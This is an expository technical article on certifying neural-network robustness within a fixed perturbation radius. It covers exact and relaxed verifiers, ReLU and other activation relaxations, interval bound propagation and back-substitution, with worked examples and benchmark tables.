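# Certifying neural networks within a fixed perturbation radius: relaxed verification and layer-by-layer bounds

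## The question a robustness verifier answers

Neural network robustness verification is the task of proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's decision. Researchers study it because of adversarial examples, which closely resemble ordinary inputs but lead the network to a very different output. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small to see. Attackers have broken many of the defences proposed so far. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, recall that new attacks broke several defences at one machine learning conference before the reviewers had finished with the papers. Testing cannot rule out further attacks, because even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier looks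 for a mathematical proof that covers all of them at once.

An exact verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most verifiers for larger networks therefore solve an easier, relaxed problem, chosen so that a positive answer still proves robustness.

### Networks, norm balls and margins

Most of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks. Such a network passes a vector x of input numbers, for instance pixel brightnesses, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. The resulting numbers are the layer's pre-activations. In the hidden layers each neuron then applies an activation function to its pre-activation, here the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. Starting from a⁽⁰⁾ =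 x, layer k computes

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(h⁽ᵏ⁾).

The last layer has no activation function. Its outputs are the logits, one score per class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score.

A norm and a radius ε define what counts as a small change. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the given input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The difference grows with the number of dimensions. For a 784-pixel image, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is at Euclidean distance 2.8 from the centre.

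The ℓ∞ ball is popular partly because it is convenient. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls (ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes) can be written as linear inequalities, which suits the available solvers. Neither ball is a good model of what people see as the same picture. A slight rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount, and a proof about the ball does not cover that change.

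The quantity to be controlled is the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival class. The network is robust at the given input if every margin stays positive over the whole norm ball. This turns verification into a minimisation problem. For correct class c and rival j, find

min over x in the ball of z_c(x) − z_j(x),

where z denotes the logits, and check that the answer is above zero. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write this as one minimisation over inputs and rivals together. In practice a verifier can take the rivals one at a time, nine of them for a classifier of handwritten digits. A margin is a difference of two linear functions of the last hidden layer, so it can be folded into the final weight matrix and treated as the network's single output.

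A network may give the same wrong answer over the entire ball. A verifier that uses the network's own prediction as its reference class will then prove only that the mistake is stable. Verified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at radius ε.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both with nominal value 0. The perturbation is ℓ∞ with ε = 1, so each input ranges over [−1, 1]. The network computes

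- h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2,
- a1 = ReLU(h1) and a2 = ReLU(h2),
- h3 = a1 + a2 − 2.5 and a3 = ReLU(h3),
- the margin f = 1 − a3.

One can think of the correct class as having a constant logit of 1 and the single rival as having logit a3.

Finding the true range of f takes four cases. If h1 and h2 are both positive, a1 + a2 = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only h1 is positive, the sum is x1 + x2, and if only h2 is positive, it is x1 − x2; neither exceeds 2. If neither is positive, the sum is 0. So a1 + a2 always lies between 0 and 2, which keeps h3 in [−2.5, −0.5]. The last ReLU therefore always outputs 0, and f = 1 at every point of the ball, so the network is robust by a comfortable margin.

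The reason is that the neuron a1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and a2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so no input gives both values. A method that ignores the relationship between the two neurons will allow combinations that never occur.

### A fixed radius or the largest safe one

Whether a network is robust over a ball of fixed radius ε is a yes-or-no question. It is easily confused with the problem of finding the largest radius at which the network is still robust, or equivalently the distance to the nearest adversarial example, often called the minimum adversarial distortion. In the small network this distance is 1.75, because the maximum of a1 + a2 over a ball of radius ε is 2ε, and f falls to zero when 2ε − 2.5 reaches 1.

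A solver that checks whether a ball of a given radius is safe can also approximate the largest safe radius. If a ball is safe, so is every smaller ball around the same point, and repeatedly halving an interval of radii therefore narrows down the threshold. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested a prototype collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft on five inputs, at five radii each. For one input, they found that the threshold lay between 0.025 and 0.05.

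A verifier that cannot always decide can still prove safety within some radius. That radius is a certified lower bound on the true threshold. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) set out to compute this bound quickly in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. The bound can be well below the threshold. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared several fast methods with exact values on small networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified radius was less than half the true threshold.

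### Why exact answers are expensive

If we knew whether each ReLU's pre-activation is positive or negative at the worst point of the ball, we could restrict the search to inputs with that sign pattern. Linear inequalities define this set of inputs, and the network is linear on it, so for an ℓ∞ ball the minimisation becomes a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ sign patterns.

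This alone does not rule out a shortcut. The evidence against one is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Katz and colleagues gave such a reduction in 2017, but it relied on a small group of ReLUs to force each input close to 0 or 1, and those ReLUs let through every value in between. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired the error in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

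The construction encodes a 3-SAT formula as a small ReLU network. Each of the formula's n variables becomes an input between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute the input's distance from ½, which reaches ½ only if the input is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause becomes one ReLU, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals' values and a negated variable x counts as 1 − x. If every input is 0 or 1, this term is zero exactly when the clause is satisfied. The network outputs the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause terms. This output can reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment, so an algorithm that could always determine which outputs a small ReLU network can reach could also solve 3-SAT.

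Strictly, deciding whether a violating input exists is in NP, while deciding that none exists is in the complementary class, co-NP. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding robustness at a fixed ε in the ℓ∞ norm is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The literature usually calls the problem NP-hard or NP-complete.

The problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Weng and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 safe radius within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, and remains so when a fixed numerical tolerance is allowed.

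Verification is hard in the worst case, but exact verifiers exist. One family uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Reluplex, an SMT verifier by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. On a network with 300 ReLUs, it took 6 seconds to prove one input safe at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1. The other family uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which each unstable ReLU, one whose proved bounds lie on both sides of zero, gets a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). The computation required grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Tjeng and colleagues saw this in two networks of identical shape, each with 4,804 ReLUs, that were trained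 differently. One had about 121 unstable ReLUs per input and took 3.5 seconds on average, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds. Their solver also handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but that network had been trained in a way that left few of them unstable.

### What a lower bound proves

Proving robustness requires only a lower bound L on the minimum margin for each rival class, not the exact minimum. If every L is positive, so is every minimum margin, and no input in the ball changes the decision. These positive lower bounds together form a certificate.

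Relaxed verifiers obtain L by minimising over a set that contains every combination of neuron values that some input in the ball produces, along with others that no input produces. They typically construct this set by replacing each ReLU with a simple convex region containing its graph. Adding combinations cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound.

A negative L does not prove that the true minimum is negative, so the result is "unknown". The negative value may occur only at one of the added combinations, as it does in the small network. A method that uses only the bounds 0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ a2 ≤ 2 must allow a1 + a2 = 4, hence h3 = 1.5, and it reports f ≥ −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to show that f is positive, although f is 1 everywhere.

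Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Reluplex and the MILP verifier are both sound and complete, given enough time. Relaxed verifiers are sound but incomplete, and we call them inexact verifiers here. A complete verifier also leaves inputs undecided if it reaches a time limit before finishing.

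Some authors swap the words "sound" and "complete". *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) calls convex relaxation "complete, but unsound" because its basic query is whether the network can reach a given output, and a relaxation sometimes counts unreachable outputs as reachable. When the query is whether an input is robust, the same error can stop a relaxation from certifying a robust input, but it never leads it to certify one that is not robust. Whether "unsound" means that the certificates are unreliable therefore depends on which query the author has in mind.

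### Attacks and certificates as a bracket

If an inexact verifier certifies 80% of a test set, the other 20% could be vulnerable inputs or merely undecided ones. An attack helps to tell them apart. The standard choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced. It extends an older attack that took one large step in the direction of the sign of the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss rises. As *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, PGD takes many small steps of this kind:

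x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇J(x)) ).

Here J is the loss, α the step size, and Π the projection back into the norm ball, which for ℓ∞ clips each coordinate to its allowed range. The attack usually starts from several random points. Madry and colleagues found that different starts reached similar losses, and argued from this that PGD comes close to the worst case for any gradient-based attack (summarised in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026).

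PGD can prove that a network is not robust by finding an input that the network gets wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In the small network with the radius enlarged to 2, the point (2, 0) gives a margin of −0.5 and is an adversarial example. But f is flat around the nominal input, so the gradient there is zero and PGD never moves if it starts there. A random start gives PGD a nonzero gradient only if it lands where a1 + a2 exceeds 2.5.

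True robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, therefore lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack, both of which can be computed. No sound verifier can certify more than the accuracy under PGD. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact value for several MNIST networks because their solver decided every test image. The rows below are for one architecture, trained separately for each radius with the method of Wong and Kolter. The last column uses that method's own relaxed certificates.

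| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Verified accuracy, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.1, the gap between accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy is less than two percentage points, mostly because the verifier fails to certify some robust images. At ε = 0.4 the gap is 23 points. PGD misses adversarial examples for almost 10% of the images, and the relaxed verifier fails to certify more than 13% of the images even though they are robust. These networks are favourable cases, since they were trained to optimise the same bound that certifies them. On a network trained for a different relaxation, at ε = 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 88.49% and the earlier certificates covered 65.23% of the images. The exact solver reached its time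 limit on many images, so the true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 69.19% and 85.64%.

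## Replacing each activation function by a convex region

The activation functions are the only nonlinear part of a ReLU network. A relaxed verifier can therefore leave every weight matrix unchanged and loosen only the relation between each pre-activation h and its output a = ReLU(h). It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on h over the norm ball. The next section describes the separate calculation that supplies these layer bounds.

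### The triangle relaxation

Suppose that l < 0 < u. Between l and u, the graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex region that contains the graph must contain these three points, and hence the whole triangle between them. The triangle also contains the graph, so it is the smallest convex region that does. Three inequalities describe it:

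a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), with slope u/(u − l).

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these inequalities in an exact verifier to rule out many combinations of ReLU states at once. Wong and Kolter dropped the case analysis, used the lower bound from the relaxed problem by itself as a certificate, and trained networks to improve that bound.

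Stable neurons don't need the triangle relaxation. If l ≥ 0, then a = h, and if u ≤ 0, then a = 0. Both equations are linear, so the verifier can encode them exactly. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear on the whole ball and the relaxed minimum equals the true minimum.

For an unstable neuron, the loss is the vertical gap between the triangle's upper edge and the ReLU. The gap is u(h − l)/(u − l) when h is negative and −l(u − h)/(u − l) when h is positive. It grows as h rises to 0 and then shrinks, so it is largest at h = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). The triangle has a base of length |l| along the horizontal axis and height u, so its area is |l|u/2.

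In the small network of the previous section, h1 and h2 both range over [−2, 2], so for each neuron the upper edge is a = 0.5h + 1, the largest gap is 1 and the area is 2. At the nominal input, both pre-activations and both outputs are 0, but the relaxation allows each neuron any output from 0 to 1.

The largest gap can also be written 1/(1/u + 1/|l|), which is always less than both u and |l|. The gap is therefore small for a neuron that barely crosses zero. With bounds [−0.1, 2], for example, it is below 0.1. When both bounds are wide, the upper edge is loose, which is the first reason layer bounds matter. Suppose a careless calculation gave [−10, 10] for h1. The upper edge would then be 0.5h + 5, which allows an output of 6 at h = 2, although the neuron never exceeds 2. With no finite bounds at all, only a ≥ 0 and a ≥ h would remain, and a1 could be arbitrarily large. Since a large a1 raises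 the rival's score, the verifier would have no lower bound on the margin.

Wong and Kolter plotted the true and relaxed sets of outputs for random networks with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.05 the two sets were very close, but by ε = 0.25 the relaxed set was much larger. A bigger ball makes more neurons unstable and enlarges the triangle of each one.

### One upper line and one lower line

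If a triangle replaces the activation function of every unstable neuron, minimising the margin over an ℓ∞ ball is a linear program with variables for every neuron. Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to run a standard solver on this program for each image and each rival class. Faster methods work backwards from the margin, replacing neurons with linear bounds layer by layer until the expression depends only on the input.

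The triangle's two lower edges are a nuisance here. As Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, a sum containing p neurons with positive coefficients would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, since each neuron offers a choice of two lines. Their verifier, DeepPoly, keeps the upper edge and a single lower line,

a ≥ αh, with α anywhere in [0, 1].

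The line αh is a valid lower bound on the ReLU for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αh ≤ 0 when h is negative and αh ≤ h when h is positive. A slope above 1 would put the line above the ReLU for positive h, and a slope below 0 would do so for negative h.

The single lower line adds two thin triangles to the region, one on each side of zero, and the total area becomes

|l|u/2 + αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

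This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly minimizes the area by choosing α = 0 if u ≤ |l| and α = 1 otherwise. For the bounds [−2, 2], the area is 4 for every α, twice that of the triangle. With α = 1, the region also includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

The region with the smallest area may not give the best certificate, because that depends on how later layers use the neuron. The verifier uses the lower line where a larger output raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces the margin. Since every α in [0, 1] gives a valid proof, a verifier can search for good values by gradient ascent, as a later section explains.

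Keeping only one lower line loosens the bound less than one would expect from the areas. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, note that for any weighted sum of a layer's ReLU outputs, some choice of slopes makes the minimum of the linear bound equal to the true minimum, where both are taken over the box formed by the layer bounds of all its neurons. One can check this neuron by neuron. If the weight is positive, the smallest contribution is 0, and setting α = 0 makes the lower line attain it. If the weight is negative, the smallest contribution is at h = u, where the upper line meets the ReLU.

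The loss therefore comes from the impossible combinations in the box. In the small network |h1| + |h2| never exceeds 2, so the pairs (h1, h2) that can occur fill a diamond with half the area of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], and the corner (2, 2) lies outside it. The layer bounds cannot be tightened to remove this corner, because [−2, 2] is already the exact range of each neuron.

### Parallel lines and zonotopes

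Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The region is then a parallelogram whose vertical height is −ul/(u − l) everywhere, equal to the triangle's maximum vertical height. Its area is |l|u, twice the triangle's.

Parallel lines suit a representation called a zonotope. It writes every neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), built their verifier DeepZ on it. Linear layers are exact in this form. Each unstable ReLU adds one new noise term e, which moves the output between the two parallel lines:

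a = λh + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

In the small network, a1 becomes 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5e1 and a2 becomes 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5e2. The x2 terms cancel when the two are added, leaving x1 + 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2, which is at most 3. Separate intervals for the two neurons would give an upper bound of 4.

Singh and colleagues also proved that λ = u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. For flatter slopes, the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which falls as λ rises, and for steeper slopes it is λ|l|(u − l), which grows with λ. The two expressions are equal at λ = u/(u − l), so the area is smallest there. The table compares the regions for a symmetric neuron and a lopsided one.

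| Region | Area | Bounds [−2, 2] | Bounds [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −lu/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two lines, α = 0 | u(u − l)/2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two lines, α = 1 | −l(u − l)/2 | 4 | 2 |
| Parallel lines | −lu | 4 | 3 |
| Interval only, 0 ≤ a ≤ u | u(u − l) | 8 | 12 |

DeepPoly's choice between α = 0 and α = 1 never gives a larger area than the parallelogram, and the two areas are equal only when u = |l|.

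DeepZ's running time depends on the number of noise terms, so it rises with ε as more neurons become unstable. On an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to certify, DeepZ certified 97% of the tested cases at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Some of the cases it failed to certify may be vulnerable.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other curved functions

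The same approach works for any activation function that fits between two lines over [l, u], which is all that CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), requires. The hard part is finding good lines. A curved function has no stable case where it is exactly linear, so every neuron must be relaxed unless l = u.

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If both bounds are positive, the straight line joining the endpoints of the graph lies below the curve and serves as the lower line. If both are negative, it lies above the curve and serves as the upper line. When the interval contains zero, this line may cross the curve, so DeepPoly uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u instead. The curve is at least this steep between them, so a line with this slope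 stays below the curve if it starts at the left endpoint and above it if it ends at the right endpoint. DeepZ uses this slope for both lines in every case.

For tanh on [−2, 2], the slope at the ends is only 0.07 and the two parallel lines are 1.65 apart, although tanh itself varies by less than 2. On [−0.5, 0.5], an interval a quarter as wide, the slope at the ends is 0.79 and the lines are 0.14 apart, which makes the band about twelve times narrower.

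Some functions, such as the parametric ReLU, need only a small change to the ReLU rule. The parametric ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope s instead of setting them to zero. For s between 0 and 1, the lower line may have any slope in [s, 1], and the upper line again joins the endpoints. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) extended the relaxation in this way to verify a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. Ordinary ReLUs would have made verification easier, but they lowered image quality by about 2 decibels.

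GELU, the activation function used in GPT and BERT, is harder to bound. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its output falls below zero for negative inputs and then rises, so the rule for S-shaped functions does not apply.

### Max pooling

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of several inputs, so its bounds are planes in several variables. If the lower bound of one input exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the neuron always outputs that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest lower bound as the lower plane and the largest upper bound, a constant, as the upper plane.

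Ehlers instead limits the output d, for inputs c₁, …, c_k with lower bounds l₁, …, l_k, by

d ≤ Σcᵢ − Σlᵢ + max lᵢ.

Ehlers calls his constraints the tightest possible linear ones, but this is true only if one ignores the inputs' upper bounds. For two inputs in [0, 2], his formula gives d ≤ c₁ + c₂. This bound is exact at (0, 0), where DeepPoly's constant bound is 2, but it is 4 at (2, 2), where DeepPoly's bound of 2 is exact.

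According to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), max pooling still had no standard relaxation in 2022. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) proposes minimising the volume between the upper and lower bounding planes. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the midpoint, so this means choosing the upper plane that is lowest at the midpoint and the lower plane that is highest there. MaxLin, the method of *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), treats a ReLU layer and the max pooling after it as one block. Its upper plane is provably the tightest for the block if the ReLUs use the triangle's upper edge.

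### Computing the lines automatically

Until recently, researchers who wanted adjustable lines for a new activation function had to derive them by hand or break the function into simpler parts. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace this work by a general recipe called SLiR. It takes any slope m and shifts the line up just far enough to clear the function f:

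b(m) = max over x in [l, u] of f(x) − mx.

The line mx + b(m) is then an upper bound for any slope m. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower bound. For a ReLU on [−2, 2] with m = 0.5, f(x) − mx reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends, which gives the triangle's upper edge, 0.5h + 1.

For sigmoid and tanh, a formula gives the points where the function has slope m, and only those points and the two ends need to be checked. For functions such as GELU, SLiR first encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments, which it can place safely using only a limit on how steep the function can be. It builds these chains once. Computing b(m) for a new slope then takes little computation, so it is practical to improve the slopes by gradient steps. SLiR also restricts the slopes to those that occur on the edge of the graph's convex hull over [l, u], since a line with any other slope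 is worse than one of these. The permitted slopes, like the offsets, therefore depend on the layer bounds.

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks with six activation functions, using 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The radius was 8/255 for MNIST and 1/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how many images SLiR and the best of four earlier methods each certified. The PGD columns show how many withstood attack.

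| Activation | MNIST: PGD | Best earlier | SLiR | CIFAR-10: PGD | Best earlier | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 88 | 16 | 25 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 75 | 60 | 20 | 21 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 11 | 86 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 27 | 28 |
| Mish | 92 | 28 | 66 | 60 | 19 | 20 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 76 | 61 | 24 | 23 |

The largest gain is for LiSHT, x·tanh(x), on MNIST, where SLiR certified 86 images, compared with 11. Most of the gain comes from better starting lines, since SLiR certified 81 images before any gradient steps. α-CROWN, a leading verifier that also optimises its slopes, certified none at that stage and 9 after optimisation. It has no ready-made relaxation for many of these functions, so it splits them into elementary operations, each with its own error. For GELU, α-CROWN does have a hand-made relaxation, and the difference is much smaller,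 75 images against 70. On an older set of fully connected networks, both methods certified 33 images for sigmoid, while SLiR certified 21 for tanh and α-CROWN certified 20.

SLiR is slower than most competing methods. With optimisation, it took 5,794 seconds on the 100 MNIST images for GELU, compared with 3,488 for α-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, it certified at most two more images than the best earlier method, and one fewer for Swish. For five of the six functions, it certified at most slightly more than a third of the images that withstood PGD. Kern and colleagues suggest that the pre-activation ranges were narrower in the CIFAR-10 networks, which would leave less room for choosing a better slope.

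## Computing bounds for every layer: intervals and linear bounds

A verifier computes the layer bounds l and u one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each pre-activation in the first layer is a linear function w·x + b of the input. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the nominal input x₀, every coordinate can take its worst value independently of the others, so the exact range is w·x₀ + b ± ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). From the second layer on, finding a neuron's exact range is NP-hard, so practical methods instead compute an interval that contains it.

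### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, stores only two numbers per neuron. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the same matrix with zeros in place of its positive entries. If the previous layer's outputs lie between a_lo and a_hi, this layer's pre-activations lie between

l = W⁺a_lo + W⁻a_hi + b and u = W⁺a_hi + W⁻a_lo + b.

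The lower bound uses the smallest value of each output with a positive weight and the largest value of each output with a negative weight. If the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the bounds after the activation are its values at l and u.

Computing the formula directly takes four matrix products per layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reduces this to two by representing each interval by its centre c and radius r. The new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The whole calculation then takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network.

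In the small network, a1 + a2 has centre 2 and radius 2. Interval arithmetic therefore places h3 in [−2.5, 1.5] and gives f ≥ −0.5, the inconclusive bound from the first section.

The loss comes from adding the intervals of a1 and a2 as if the two values were independent, and it would occur even without ReLUs. The sum h1 + h2 equals 2x1 and lies in [−2, 2], but adding the intervals of h1 and h2 gives [−4, 4]. Intervals can therefore be loose even when every neuron in the network is stable.

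The error compounds with depth. Across two linear layers the true radius is |W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾|r, but intervals give |W⁽²⁾||W⁽¹⁾|r, which can be larger because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative products. Wong and Kolter measured the effect on one of their random networks with four hidden layers, at ε = 0.05. One output's true range was [1.81, 1.85], but intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47], about 600 times as wide, or roughly a factor of five per hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues agree that interval bounds are often weak for arbitrary networks, but use them because training can adapt a network until the bounds become tight, as a later section describes.

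A verifier can easily avoid part of this loss of precision by folding the subtraction of logits into the last weight matrix before computing any interval. Suppose the correct class has the logit a + 1 and its rival the logit a, with a in [0, 2]. Separate intervals give at least 1 for the first and at most 2 for the second, so they only guarantee a margin of at least −1. With the subtraction folded in, a cancels and the verifier gets the true margin, which is always 1.

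### Back-substitution

To keep track of the shared inputs, a verifier can bound each pre-activation by a linear function of the input. It starts with the pre-activation written as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and works backwards. To get an upper bound, it repeats two operations.

1. Replace each activation by one of its two lines: the upper line if the activation's coefficient is positive, the lower line if it is negative.
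2. Replace each pre-activation h by its definition, Wa + b, and collect the terms that belong to the same earlier neuron.

When only input coordinates remain, the expression is a linear upper bound that holds on the whole ball. For a lower bound, the two lines are swapped. The sign of the accumulated coefficient, not of any single weight, determines which line is used, so the same neuron may contribute its upper line to one bound and its lower line to another.

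In the small network both coefficients in h3 are positive, and the upper line for each neuron is 0.5h + 1:

h3 = a1 + a2 − 2.5
≤ (0.5h1 + 1) + (0.5h2 + 1) − 2.5
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.5
= x1 − 0.5 ≤ 0.5.

Interval bounds do not capture the cancellation of x2 in the third line. For the lower bound, the line αh gives h3 ≥ α(h1 + h2) − 2.5 = 2αx1 − 2.5, whose minimum is −2α − 2.5. Slopes of 0, 0.5 and 1 give lower bounds of −2.5, −3.5 and −4.5. The true range is [−2.5, −0.5], so slope 0 happens to give the exact lower end here.

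The margin comes next. With the bounds [−2.5, 0.5], the third neuron is unstable and its upper line is (h3 + 2.5)/6. Since a3 has the coefficient −1 in f, a lower bound on f needs this upper line:

f = 1 − a3 ≥ 1 − (h3 + 2.5)/6 ≥ 1 − (x1 + 2)/6 ≥ 0.5.

The result is positive, so the network is certified. The slopes 0.5 and 1 give the same result, 0.5, because the worst case is at h3 = u, where the upper line meets the ReLU whatever l is. In a larger network, the neurons can rarely all reach their upper bounds at the same input. An unnecessarily low l then loosens the final bound, because it raises the upper line everywhere to the left of u.

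The last step, minimising a linear function over the ball, has a closed form for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1:

min of w·x + v = w·x₀ + v − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an ℓ∞ ball and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 ball. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, h1 and h2 in the small network range over [−1.41, 1.41], their upper lines are 0.5h + 0.71, and h3 ≤ x1 − 1.09 ≤ −0.09. The third neuron is therefore stable, and the bound on f is exactly 1.

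A verifier can also carry linear bounds forwards, storing two linear functions of the input for each neuron. Xu, Shi and colleagues call this forward mode in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Forward mode can lose cancellations between neurons. Suppose a later layer contains p = a1 + 1 and q = a1 + 2, both always positive, and the network then computes p − q, which is always −1. In a backward pass, the two a1 terms cancel before any line replaces them, so the answer is exact. In a forward pass with lower slope 0, the bounds are p ≤ 0.5h1 + 2 and q ≥ 2, so p − q ≤ 0.5h1 ≤ 1, which is no better than intervals. DeepZ, the zonotope verifier of the previous section, also works forwards but avoids this loss, because the same noise term represents the uncertainty about a1 in both p and q and cancels in the difference.

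### Order and cost

The lines for a ReLU depend on its l and u, so a verifier must bound a neuron before relaxing it. In the small network, the bound on f depended on the bounds on h3, which depended on those on h1 and h2. In general, the verifier bounds each neuron of layer 2 by treating it as the network's output and substituting back to the input. It then does the same for layer 3, using the new lines for layer 2, and continues layer by layer up to the margin.

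The lines also depend on ε, so a search for the largest certified radius must recompute all layer bounds at every trial radius. For the small network with radius ε, intervals give h3 ≤ 4ε − 2.5 and back-substitution gives h3 ≤ 3ε − 2.5. The margin is provably positive up to ε = 0.875 with intervals and up to ε ≈ 1.17 with back-substitution, while the true threshold is 1.75.

Most of the running time goes into bounding the hidden layers. If each of m layers has n neurons, bounding one layer means tracking n expressions at once. Moving them back one layer requires multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. Layer k needs about k such steps, so all m layers need about m²/2. The total is O(m²n³), the figure that *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* gives for CROWN. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the running time, and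 doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. Interval propagation needs about 2mn² multiplications, so for six layers of 500 neurons, back-substitution takes roughly 750 times as many.

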